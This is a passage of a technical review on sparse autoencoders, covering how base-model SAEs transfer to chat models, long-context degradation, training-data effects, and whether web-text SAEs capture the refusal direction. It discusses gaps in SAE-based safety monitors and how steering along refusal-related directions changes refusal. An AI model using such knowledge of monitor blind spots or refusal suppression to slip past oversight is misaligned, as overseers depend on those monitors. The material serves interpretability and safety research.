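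On the users' prompts, a base SAE sometimes lowered the loss, as had happened with Qwen. Lieberum and colleagues also ran base SAEs on prompts to the smaller Gemma 2 2B chat model. They judged from the FVU that these SAEs transferred well, but had no chat SAEs for a model of that size to compare them with.

### The "re-weighting" guess

On the 9B model's replies, the gap between base and chat SAEs was wider in FVU than in loss. A change in the overall length of the activation vectors doesn't explain this. If chat training had made them all longer or shorter, an SAE with fixed thresholds would activate too many or too few latents. But when Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the chat model's activations to the base model's average length, fewer latents were active and the tradeoff between sparsity and error got very slightly worse.

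They speculate instead that fine-tuning mostly "re-weights" features the base model already has, and also adds some chat-specific features that matter less for next-token prediction. An SAE can handle re-weighting because the encoder computes a new score for every latent at every token. If a feature becomes stronger, its latent gets a higher score and the decoder adds more of the same direction. But if the dictionary has no direction for a new feature, most of that feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

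The two measures treat that error differently. Write the error as $\varepsilon = \hat{x} - x$. For a small error, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx g^\top \varepsilon + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H\, \varepsilon$$

where $g$ is the slope of the loss at $x$ and $H$ its curvature. FVU depends on $\|\varepsilon\|^2$, which counts an error equally in every direction. The loss counts it only in directions where $g$ or $H$ is large. Suppose, as an invented example, that chat training adds a feature holding 5% of the variance, that the base SAE misses it completely, and that the loss is flat in that direction. FVU then rises by 0.05 and the loss stays the same.

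The guess that chat training adds new features fits both measurements, but they would also fit if chat training slightly rotated many existing features, leaving a small error on each. The error vectors could show which explanation is right, because new features would concentrate the extra error in a few directions, while slight rotations would spread it over thousands. FVU can't distinguish the two because it adds up the error over all directions.

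Features that matter little for average next-token prediction could still determine how the model responds to a rare request. Lieberum and colleagues recommend further tests on multi-turn conversations and on rollouts that target particular behaviours.

### Other languages and ordinary web text

In the earlier comparison of text types, Lieberum and colleagues changed the text but not the model. They ran base SAEs on the base models with separate parts of the Pile, using about 65,000 latents for the 2B model and 131,000 for the 9B model. Loss rose most on Europarl, the multilingual parliamentary proceedings.

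A web-trained SAE should handle formal, edited prose like Europarl's well in English, so language is a plausible cause, although the comparison doesn't isolate it. If someone uses a base SAE to monitor a chat model, a conversation in Polish or Greek could combine the problems of changed weights and a different language. The test on Gemma's replies gives one overall score, which could hide poor results in less common languages.

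*Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* tests base-model SAEs on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, using the same text so that only the weights differ. The paper's main experiments used the chat version because it answers multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology better, but Gemma Scope had only base SAEs for that size. On 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, inserting the SAE reconstruction added 0.8631 nats to the base model's loss and 0.8860 to the chat model's.

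The difference of 0.023 nats lowers the typical probability of the correct token by only about 2%, so the SAE transfers to the chat model almost perfectly. But it is a poor substitute for the activation it replaces even on the base model, where it increases the loss by 0.86 nats and so cuts that probability by 58%.

The same paper also gives some evidence about what the latents mean in the chat model, which loss doesn't measure. The experimenters tried to make the model fail biology questions by picking ten latents that were active on biology text and setting each to a large negative value wherever it activated. This pushes the model's activation opposite to the latent's direction. The model then answered fewer of the questions correctly. The experimenters also pushed along the directions of randomly chosen latents at the same tokens as a control, which removed much less of the biology knowledge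 and raised the loss more. The base SAE's biology directions therefore still had a specific effect in the chat model.

The older Gemma v1 2B chat model gave a different result. Its SAE had been trained on the chat model itself, but random directions worked just as well as the chosen ones. Training an SAE on the target model therefore doesn't guarantee that its directions will have specific effects. The two experiments differ in model, layer and SAE, so they don't establish that reuse is better.

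### Llama, Dream and the last layer

For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs cover all 32 layers, so testing them on the chat version can show at which layers they fail. The team ran the 64 residual-stream SAEs, two per layer, on the chat version with about 4,000 conversations from WildChat, a public set of chats between real users and ChatGPT. The test therefore used replies that Llama didn't write.

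At every layer except the last, He and colleagues found no significant worsening in loss increase or L0. Halfway through the model, at layer 15, the larger SAE raised the base model's loss by 0.162 nats and the chat model's by only 0.090, with the same L0. They think predictions on the chat text are less sensitive to errors in the activation, and they warn against concluding that the SAE suits the chat model better. The model and the text both changed, and there was no chat SAE for comparison, so it's impossible to tell from these scores how much each change contributed.

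Performance did get worse at the last layer, 31, for both SAE sizes. He and colleagues note that the activations there come just before the model's final normalisation step, but they don't investigate further.

The exception in Dream-7B, the diffusion model discussed earlier, is similar. *DLM-Scope* compares base and chat SAEs, each with about 16,000 latents, at layers 1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27 of the chat version. The base SAE raised the loss noticeably more than the chat SAE only at layer 27. The gap was especially large on rollouts, where the chat model wrote 30 tokens in reply to an instruction.

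Some of the agreement in early layers is less informative than it looks. In Dream's shallow layers, inserting a very sparse SAE can *lower* the loss, so a good loss score there doesn't prove that the reconstruction is accurate. Explained variance is a useful second check, but both *DLM-Scope* and *Llama Scope* define it as

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2}$$

without subtracting the mean activation in the denominator. An SAE that always output the mean would score 0 under the usual definition but more than 0 under this one. Their scores are comparable within each study but not with one minus Gemma Scope's FVU.

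*DLM-Scope* suggests that the deepest layers differ because the base SAE lacks directions that the chat model needs for following instructions. A more general reason is that the model uses the activation at the end of the network only to score each word or word piece it could produce, by normalising the activation and multiplying it by an output matrix. The activation therefore has to represent the model's choice of words, which instruction tuning deliberately changes. Activations in the middle carry more information about the text so far, which there is less reason for chat training to alter. Gao and colleagues trained their GPT-4 SAEs five-sixths of the way through the network because they wanted a layer with many features that was not yet specialised for next-token prediction.

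An error at the last layer also does more direct damage than one in the middle, because it goes almost straight into the output scores. An error in the middle first passes through many more modules, some of which may be unaffected by it or partly cancel it. This difference would hurt a chat SAE as well, so it can't produce the gap on its own, but it can make a small mismatch do significant harm.

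The divergence may be confined to the final layers. *Llama Scope* tested all 32 layers, and only the last stood out. *DLM-Scope* has no SAEs between layers 23 and 27, so its results don't show where the divergence starts. The comparison on Gemma 2 9B stopped at layer 31 of 42, so it didn't test that model's final layers.

### How position gets into an activation

An SAE trained only on short passages may do badly on token 8,000 of a long one, even when the words there are ordinary. This can only happen if the activation depends on the token's position or on text much earlier in the passage.

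GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it directly to the token's vector before the first layer. An SAE then has to reconstruct the position along with everything else. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching*, an exploratory study of the small version of GPT-2, plots the average activity of SAE latents at each position. The average rises and falls about twice over the 1,024 positions in most layers, and four times in layers 1 to 3. Setting the position vectors to zero, or shuffling them, made the pattern disappear.

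Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use rotary position embeddings instead. Attention works by comparing a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token. With rotary embeddings, the model first rotates each of these vectors by an angle that depends on its position. If $R_m$ is the rotation for position $m$, the score between a query $q$ at position $m$ and a key $k$ at position $n$ is

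$$(R_m q)^\top (R_n k) = q^\top R_{n-m}\, k$$

For a given query and key, only the distance $n-m$ matters, and the model never adds a position vector to the residual stream.

Position can still affect a model's activations indirectly. An attention head outputs a weighted average of values from the current token and all earlier ones. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the start-of-text marker's value gets a weight of 1/64 at token 64 and 1/8,192 at token 8,192. Later layers can use the size of that contribution as a rough measure of position. Real heads are not this uniform, but many of their averages change as the context grows.

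Long passages can also link parts of the text that are too far apart to fit in a short one. A contract may define a term on its first page and use it 6,000 tokens later. A user may return to a request that the model refused an hour earlier. Any feature that tracks such a link will be rare or absent in training passages of a few dozen tokens, so the SAE is unlikely to learn a direction for it.

In Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction error for attention outputs rises with position but is nearly flat after 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, the error peaks at about the tenth token and then falls slightly. They suggest that attention is most useful for following long-range connections, while MLPs do more local work, such as recognising short phrases. The reconstructions' effect on next-token loss was too noisy to measure well, although it seemed slightly smaller at the first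 few tokens.

### Passages longer than the training data

The length of the passages used to train SAEs varies a lot. Gao et al. used 64 tokens, which they list as a limitation because such short passages may not bring out GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. He et al. cut their documents off at 1,024 tokens, which is still only about two pages of English. OpenAI used the same length for its GPT-4o SAE.

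He and colleagues also tested their SAEs on longer text. They took every document with more than 8,192 tokens from L-Eval, a set of tests for long-context models, and cut each one to that length. They ran the resulting 166 documents, about 1.3 million tokens, through the base model. Over the last 1,024 tokens of these documents, the average squared error was 0.0086, 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 rose from 50 to 55. The error had roughly levelled off by the end of the documents.

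That is a mild decline for passages eight times as long as any in training. Looking only at the 12% figure somewhat understates it, because the SAEs had a higher error even though they used 10% more latents. L0 could rise because He and colleagues replaced the TopK SAEs' fixed number of active latents with a fixed threshold after training. If the SAEs had been limited to 50 latents per token, the error would probably have risen further.

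Part of the increase could come from subject matter and style rather than length, because the L-Eval documents come from a different source than the training data. Comparing the first 1,024 tokens of each document with the last 1,024 would remove most of that difference. He et al. expect a little fine-tuning on long documents to improve the scores, but they left this for future work.

There is little evidence about longer contexts. Llama 3.1 8B accepts up to 128,000 tokens, sixteen times the length in this test, and the transcript of an AI agent working on a large programming task can be even longer. Unlike an L-Eval document, such a transcript also switches between instructions, code, error messages and the model's own replies, with template markers throughout. The test used the base model, so it doesn't cover the combination of new weights and long text. It also measured only error and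 L0, not whether latents keep their meanings late in a document. Evaluations of newer suites have mostly used short passages. For instance, McDougall and colleagues computed their main scores for Gemma Scope 2 on sequences of 1,024 tokens.

Long transcripts would be a problem for monitoring even if SAEs didn't get worse with length. Suppose a latent for a dangerous behaviour activates by mistake on one token in 100,000, independently at each token. A 1,000-token conversation then has a 1% chance of at least one false alarm, but a 200,000-token transcript has an 86% chance. A threshold that works on short chats may be useless on agent transcripts, so anyone monitoring long transcripts needs to measure false alarms on text of that length.

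### What newer suites train on

The training text has a large effect on which latents an SAE learns. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* also compares pairs of SAEs for GPT-2 small, counting a latent as shared if the other SAE has one with a very similar direction. Two SAEs with 12,288 latents shared about 55% of them when they had the same training text and differed only in their random starting weights. The share was 29% when one SAE was trained on the Pile and the other on RedPajama, which are both broad collections, and 6% for RedPajama and TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. GPT-2 small is very small by current standards, but the result is a reason to check an SAE's training text as carefully as the model it was made for.

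Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a suite of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, in 2025. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* states that every base SAE has a counterpart fine-tuned for the chat model. The suite covers all layers of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For research on behavioural traits, the announcement recommends residual-stream SAEs with about 262,000 latents and an L0 of 30 to 60.

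To make the chat SAEs, McDougall and colleagues took user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and had each Gemma chat model write the replies. They started training from the finished base SAEs, which made training faster and sparsity more stable. This also makes the two versions easy to compare, because each latent in the chat SAE began as a particular latent in the base SAE.

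To support this recipe, McDougall and colleagues cite the 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues as evidence that an SAE keeps its reconstruction quality and the interpretability of its latents when moved from a base model to a chat model. That study supports the claim about reconstruction quality but didn't test interpretability.

The main evaluations of Gemma Scope 2 also don't establish how well the chat SAEs handle conversation. McDougall and colleagues used text like Gemma 3's pretraining data unless noted otherwise, and their automated interpretability scores are for a base model. They also trained a few SAEs further with Karvonen's method. That method favours features that affect next-token predictions, so it may not help much with the low-impact chat features in the re-weighting guess.

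Other recent suites still use pretraining or web text. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides residual-stream SAEs for every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Six are base models, and the seventh is the chat version of Qwen3.5-27B. The team trained all of the SAEs, including those for the chat model, on Alibaba's in-house pretraining data. They also filtered out activations with extreme norms during training, so the SAEs were not trained to reconstruct them. Most of these activations came from the first token of a passage in two of the Qwen3 models.

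The team proposes uses that go well beyond pretraining text, including classifying toxic messages in several languages and stopping a model from switching into Chinese in the middle of an English answer. One method discourages this switching by using SAE latents during supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights while the SAE stays the same, so the mismatch between them could grow as training continues.

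In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) present Qwen3-Instruct SAE, a suite for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. They trained it on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The reconstruction scores are also for chat models processing web pages, since they were computed on held-out pages from the same collection, 1,024 tokens at a time. Amplifying some of the latents pushes the models towards refusing, so an SAE trained on web text can still have directions that influence refusal.

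| Suite | Models the SAEs were trained on | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, by Lieberum and colleagues | Base Gemma 2; chat version of the 9B model at three layers | Pretraining-style documents, with chat markers added for the chat SAEs |
| Llama Scope, by He, Shu and colleagues | Base Llama 3.1 8B | SlimPajama, a public pretraining collection |
| Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues | Base and chat Gemma 3 | Pretraining-style text for base SAEs; then the chat models' own rollouts for chat SAEs |
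| *DLM-Scope* | Base Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B; chat version of Dream-7B | The Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Six base Qwen models and one chat model | In-house pretraining data |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE, by He, Wang and colleagues | Three Qwen3 chat models | Educational web pages |

Of these six suites, only Gemma Scope 2 has SAEs trained on a chat model's own conversations. Anyone using the others to study a chat model in conversation is relying on the SAEs to work on a different kind of text from their training data, and often on a model with different weights.

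## The refusal direction: what a web-text autoencoder misses

In 2024, researchers trained two SAEs for the same small chat model, one on web text and one on conversations, to see how well each captured refusal. The two SAEs differed only modestly on the usual metrics, but the web-text SAE had no clean latent for refusal.

### Computing the direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a refusal direction for 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model they took a set $H$ of 128 harmful requests and a set $B$ of 128 harmless ones, and put every request into the model's chat template. They then recorded the residual-stream activation $x$ at one layer and at one of the template tokens between the request and the reply. At that point the model has processed the whole request but has not begun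 its answer. The refusal direction is the difference between the two average activations:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t \in B} x(t)$$

Every combination of layer and token position gives a slightly different vector. Arditi and colleagues tested these vectors on a separate set of requests and kept the one that affected refusal most while changing the model's other behaviour least. In each of the 13 models, the single vector they kept strongly affected whether the model refused.

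An average difference includes everything that separates the two sets of requests. Subjects that appear in only a few requests, such as fraud or malware, mostly average out. Harmful subject matter in general remains, and so does the model's preparation to refuse, because the model refuses nearly all of the harmful requests. The vector may therefore combine harmful subject matter with preparation to refuse.

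The refusal direction is useful for testing SAEs because researchers can find it without one, using only labelled requests and the model's activations. They can then look in an SAE's dictionary for a concept whose effect on behaviour they already know.

### Two SAEs for one chat model

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues used the direction this way in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (November 2024), four months after their first study of swapping SAEs between models. They trained two SAEs on the residual stream at layer 13 of 24 in the chat version of Qwen1.5 0.5B. Both had 32,768 latents, an L1 penalty and identical settings, and each was trained on 400 million tokens. One was trained on the Pile and the other on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between users and various chat models.

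They put both collections into Qwen's chat template. For the Pile, they put each passage where the user's message would go and added the markers that open the assistant's reply. Both SAEs therefore trained on the template tokens, so lack of exposure to those tokens can't explain the differences between the SAEs.

Kissane and colleagues first computed the standard scores, on 20 passages of 2,048 tokens from each collection.

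| SAE trained on | Tested on | L0 | Loss increase (nats) | Loss recovered | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 57 | 0.390 | 96.18% | 81.16% |
| Pile | LMSYS | 75 | 0.502 | 95.07% | 75.42% |
| LMSYS | Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 93.66% | 74.15% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 97.11% | 80.81% |

By these scores, the Pile SAE looks usable on conversations. It explains 75.4% of the variance there, less than six points below the LMSYS SAE's 81.2%. Explained variance on web text fell by more than eight points when the Mistral base SAE was moved to the chat model, which the same team counted as a successful transfer. The other columns are somewhat less favourable, since the Pile SAE uses 32% more latents and its extra 0.11 nats of loss lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 11%. Still, nothing in the table suggests that the Pile SAE is missing a particular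 concept.

On web text, the LMSYS SAE raises the loss by 0.616 nats, more than twice as much as the Pile SAE does, so training on conversations made the SAE more specialised rather than better overall.

### Looking for refusal in the dictionary

To find out how much of the refusal direction each SAE preserves, Kissane and colleagues took 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last token of each prompt. They passed these through the SAE, averaged the reconstructions for each kind of instruction, and subtracted one average from the other. The decoder's bias cancels, which leaves

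$$\hat r = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \Delta_i\, d_i, \qquad \Delta_i = \mathbb{E}_H[z_i] - \mathbb{E}_B[z_i]$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is how much more active latent $i$ is on harmful instructions than on harmless ones. They compared $\hat r$ with the true direction $r$ using cosine similarity and relative squared error, $\|r-\hat r\|^2/\|r\|^2$. The LMSYS SAE's $\hat r$ was much closer to $r$ on both measures.

This test picks out a kind of error that explained variance hides. If $\varepsilon = \hat x - x$ is the reconstruction error, then

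$$\hat r - r = \mathbb{E}_H[\varepsilon] - \mathbb{E}_B[\varepsilon]$$

Errors unrelated to harmfulness mostly average out, leaving those that systematically occur with harmful requests. A safety monitor most needs to avoid these errors, but they barely affect explained variance, because it is averaged over all tokens and harmful requests are rare.

The LMSYS SAE could have done well here without training on the assistants' replies. Kissane and colleagues trained another SAE on the users' instructions alone, and it also beat the Pile SAE, even though it was trained on 100 million tokens and the Pile SAE on 400 million.

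A faithful reconstruction is of little use for understanding refusal if it spreads the direction over hundreds of latents. Kissane and colleagues therefore measured how few latents would suffice. They ranked each SAE's latents by the absolute value of $\Delta_i$, took the decoder directions of the top $k$, and ran a linear regression to find the coefficients $c_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{\big\|\,r - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j\, d_j\,\big\|^2}{\|r\|^2}$$

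With $k = 1$, the smallest possible value is $1-\cos^2\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the latent's direction and $r$. The Pile SAE needed more than 32 latents to get a lower error than the LMSYS SAE did with one.

The problem is in the Pile SAE's directions, because the regression fits new coefficients and so corrects for any relevant latent that the SAE activates too weakly. The exact ratio depends on the ranking rule, though, because the latents with the largest differences in activity are not necessarily the best set for rebuilding $r$. A search through the whole dictionary might have needed fewer latents.

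Kissane and colleagues then examined the top three latents of each SAE, using the passages that activated them most in about 4 million tokens of LMSYS text.

| SAE | Difference in activity, $\Delta_i$ | What activates the latent |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 1.55 | Template tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
| LMSYS | 0.92 | The same, often with sexual content |
| LMSYS | −0.79 | Template tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |
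| Pile | 1.18 | Template tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Pile | 0.99 | Newlines and some template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | Template tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |

The LMSYS latents make sense as parts of a refusal direction, while the top two Pile latents have no obvious connection to it. Kissane and colleagues call these interpretations shallow and possibly flawed, and they knew which SAE each latent came from. But the last row, a Pile latent for template tokens after harmless text, fits the way they prepared the data. They wrapped every Pile passage as a user's message, and hardly any of those passages would have been harmful requests, so such tokens were common in the Pile SAE's training data.

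The Pile SAE's closest latent to the refusal direction is active on or around words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", wherever they occur in a message, and Kissane and colleagues interpret it as "referring to harm". A monitor that relied on this latent could flag both a news report about a bombing and a request to build a bomb in the same way, and the latent would not show whether the model was about to refuse. In a causal test, the LMSYS SAE's closest latent influenced refusal about as strongly as the refusal direction itself, while the Pile SAE's latent had a weaker effect.

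### Training text against model weights

Both of these SAEs were trained on the chat model and differ only in their training text. To find out whether the text or the model matters more, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the *base* version of Qwen1.5 0.5B, with the same tokens, settings and chat formatting. On their own training text, these SAEs explained 80.1% of the variance for LMSYS and 79.3% for the Pile, about as much as the chat model's SAEs. Kissane and colleagues then tested how well these SAEs captured the chat model's refusal direction.

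The base model's LMSYS SAE reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully than the chat model's Pile SAE, and it had a latent closer to that direction than any in the Pile SAE. For this concept, training the SAE on chat data helped more than training it on the chat model's activations.

This is surprising because developers deliberately train refusal into chat models. An SAE can only learn a direction that varies in its training activations, so the base model must already represent something similar when it processes conversations. This is possibly because the LMSYS conversations include refusals by other chat models, and a base model predicts those replies better if it can recognise the requests that lead to them. Galichin and colleagues develop the related idea that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features activate, and test it on refusal in Gemma 2 2B.

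Whether an SAE's training text matters more than the model it was trained on probably depends on how much the base and chat models differ. Base SAEs already worked fairly well on Qwen's chat model without any change to the training text. The base SAE for Gemma v1 2B failed on the chat model even on web text, so better training text would be unlikely to help enough there.

### Why a rare concept gets no latent

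Kissane and colleagues suggest that the Pile contains plenty of text about harmful things but very few harmful *instructions*, so a dedicated latent would be a poor use of a limited dictionary.

Suppose a concept occurs on a fraction $p$ of tokens and adds a component of length $s$ to their activations. If no latent captures it, the squared error on those tokens rises by $s^2$, so giving the concept its own latent lowers the average squared error by about $p s^2$. As an invented example, suppose $s^2$ is 10% of the activation variance for both a common and a rare concept.

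| How often the concept occurs | Occurrences in 400 million tokens | Average error saved, as a share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Once per thousand tokens | 400,000 | 0.01% |
| Once per million tokens | 400 | 0.00001% |

A latent for the common concept saves a thousand times as much error. The rare concept's component would have to be about 32 times as long to save as much, since $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$. The L1 penalty reduces the saving to $p\,(s-\lambda/2)^2$ for any concept with $s > \lambda/2$, but leaves the thousandfold ratio unchanged.

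A dedicated refusal latent is even less valuable if the dictionary already has an approximate substitute, such as a latent for harmful subject matter. If that latent's direction has cosine similarity $c$ with the refusal component, it can remove $c^2 s^2$ of the error by itself, and adding a refusal latent would save only $p s^2 (1-c^2)$. At $c = 0.7$, this is about half the original saving. So it is unsurprising that the Pile SAE has a general latent for harm but none for the end of a harmful request.

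Templeton and colleagues measured this kind of threshold in their SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, using the names of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. An SAE became more likely than not to have a latent for a concept when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the SAE's number of live latents. If the same rule held for Qwen, a concept would have to occur about once in 33,000 tokens to reach the threshold for an SAE with 32,768 live latents. For a concept that occurs once per million tokens, the SAE would need about a million live latents. Refusal is more abstract than the name of a city, so these figures are only a rough guide.

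*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a similar example from image models. An SAE trained on bird photographs failed to learn a dedicated latent for purple underparts, which very few of the birds had. None of the four images retrieved with the best-matching latent showed purple underparts.

Kissane and colleagues present the rarity explanation as an intuition and report no count of harmful requests in either collection. The frequency matters because a wider SAE should eventually learn a latent for such requests if they are merely rare in the Pile, but extra width will help very little if a template token almost never follows a harmful request in the training text. Kissane and colleagues propose checking this with the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, which come in several widths up to about a million latents.

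### Anthropic's biology text

A much wider SAE did not solve the problem for another safety-relevant subject. In September 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team reported finding few latents specific to biological weapons in its largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, although that SAE had 34 million latents, about a thousand times as many as the Qwen SAEs. The most relevant latents concerned resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs.

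The team then added synthetic text about the subject to the SAE's training mix. The most useful latent for recognising harmful biology prompts was now one for discussions of modifying pathogens. In the Qwen experiment, too, ordinary text produced a broad latent for harm and targeted text produced a narrower one. Anthropic calls the biology findings preliminary. They show only that latents appeared for the subject the team chose to add, so the method requires knowing in advance which concepts to look for.

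In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues tested whether the extra detail is useful by training classifiers to recognise harmful biology prompts from the activity of SAE latents. Classifiers built on an SAE trained with extra biology text did better on every test set except the one written by people. The added text and the other test sets were synthetic, so some of the improvement may come from matching the style of synthetic prompts.

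Training on a narrow subject could also cause problems. In the discussion of the Qwen study, a reader asked about training an SAE only on examples of refusal, and a reply guessed that it would split features excessively. With few concepts to learn, the SAE could use its spare latents for narrow combinations of them.

### Could a different random seed explain the result?

Kissane and colleagues trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, but two SAEs can learn different latents even from identical data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They matched each latent in one SAE with a partner in the other, and counted the latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine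 similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's.

Only about 30% of latents were shared between training runs for SAEs with 131,000 latents on a module of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for SAEs with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. The latents that activated least often were the least likely to have a match. A refusal latent in a web-text SAE would activate rarely, so it might appear in one run but not in another.

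These figures probably overstate the risk for the Qwen study. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty, the type Kissane and colleagues used, were more consistent between seeds than TopK SAEs. In the GPT-2 comparisons above, two SAEs also shared far fewer latents when their training text differed than when only their seeds did.

When a latent doesn't reappear under a new seed, the information may still be present. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most latents reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and removing them damaged reconstruction and next-token prediction much less.

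Individual unstable latents seldom reappeared in other SAEs, but together the unstable latents of each SAE spanned much the same part of the activation space. Each SAE divided that space into different directions, so the Qwen tests probably differ in how sensitive they are to the seed. The full reconstruction $\hat r$ sums all the latents, so it should vary less between seeds than the best single latent or the labels of the top three.

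Three SAEs trained on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat model's Pile SAE did: the chat model's LMSYS SAE, the one trained on instructions alone, and the base model's LMSYS SAE. A single lucky run therefore can't explain the result. The Pile SAE might still have come from an unlucky run, and training several more Pile SAEs would be a straightforward way to check.

The choice of model is a bigger limitation. Qwen1.5 0.5B is tiny, and Kissane and colleagues caution that larger models, other model families and newer types of SAE might behave differently. They do cite some evidence from other models, including Krzyzanowski's earlier observation that the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B was spread over many latents of a Gemma Scope SAE, which was trained on web-style text. They also cite McGrath's report that, for the chat version of Llama 3 8B, SAEs trained on LMSYS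 had the most effective latents for chat applications.

### Refusal latents in ready-made SAEs

Other researchers have used SAEs trained on base models and pretraining text to find latents that affect refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs to the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They selected the ten latents closest to the refusal direction at each layer, then kept the 20 from this pool with the largest estimated effect on how the reply begins.

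Yeo and colleagues repeated the search on seven categories of harmful request. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in every category, and these had the strongest influence on refusal. The others were specific to certain categories and seemed to represent harmful subjects such as violence or drugs. Suppressing these harm latents reduced the activity of the shared refusal latents by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% for random latents. The harm latents therefore seem to activate first and then trigger the refusal latents.

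This is compatible with the Qwen result because the two studies set different standards. Yeo and colleagues looked for a group of latents across all layers that together affect refusal, while Kissane and colleagues looked for one latent, or a few, that match the refusal direction at a single layer. A web-text SAE can meet the first, easier standard by spreading refusal over a couple of dozen latents. Yeo and colleagues also needed the refusal direction to find their candidates, so someone browsing the labels might not have noticed them. They found some of the selected latents hard to interpret, and recommend training SAEs on chat models' activations.

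Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for what leads a model to refuse, rather than for the refusal itself. They wrote three harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects but that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B still answers: hugging someone, running a laboratory experiment with bacteria, and getting paid by a client. For each request, they searched a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 5 for the latents that most influenced the refusal direction ten layers later. They found latents for sexual content, infectious disease and scams. Strengthening one of these made the model refuse and give a reason that matched the latent's subject.

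Web pages often discuss sex, disease and fraud, so if the rarity explanation is right, a web-text SAE should have latents for them. It should have poorer coverage of the step specific to an assistant, where a harmful subject in a *request* leads to a refusal. The study's results fit that prediction, but the study is small, with three hand-written prompts and an arbitrarily chosen layer.

A web-text SAE can also have a latent for the refusal itself, at least in some models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, applied a Qwen-Scope SAE to Qwen3-1.7B, using questions the model couldn't answer, so these refusals come from a lack of knowledge, not from safety training. The SAE divided the refusal direction among latents for the opening words of a refusal, apologies, official language and hedging. For all 30 wrongly answered questions tested, strengthening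 the latent for opening words alone changed the model's most likely next token to one that begins a refusal. Kazei worked at the last layer, where activations are close to the choice of the next word. Phrases that open a polite refusal also occur in ordinary letters and web pages.

### More than one refusal direction

The Qwen tests compare each SAE with a single vector, but later work suggests that refusal is more complicated. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews two findings from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can all control refusal. Zhao and colleagues distinguished a harmfulness direction, extracted at the user's instruction, from a refusal direction, extracted at the tokens that follow it. A model can still represent a request as harmful when its refusal has been suppressed.

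If harmfulness and refusal are separate, the average difference $r$ probably mixes them. The Pile SAE's "referring to harm" latent, which is active on the harmful words themselves, might then represent harmfulness well but score badly because $r$ also includes refusal. An SAE that correctly separated two concepts would need two latents to rebuild their mixture, so it would score lower on the single-latent test.

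Directions with similar effects can also be far apart. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the directions for several kinds of refusal and non-compliance differ geometrically, but that pushing a model along any of them makes it refuse more often in much the same way. Kazei derived three directions for Qwen3-1.7B, from a linear probe, an SAE latent and direct optimisation, and found angles of 50 to 81 degrees between them. Pushing the model along any of the three made it start a refusal in place of most made-up answers, but only about a third of these became complete refusals.

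By the $\cos^2\theta$ formula, a latent lying exactly along one of Kazei's directions would reconstruct between about 2% and 41% of another's squared length, depending on the pair. An SAE could therefore have a latent that strongly influences refusal and still score poorly against one version of the refusal direction. Researchers who test an SAE for coverage should compare it with several versions and also check how its best latents affect the model's behaviour.

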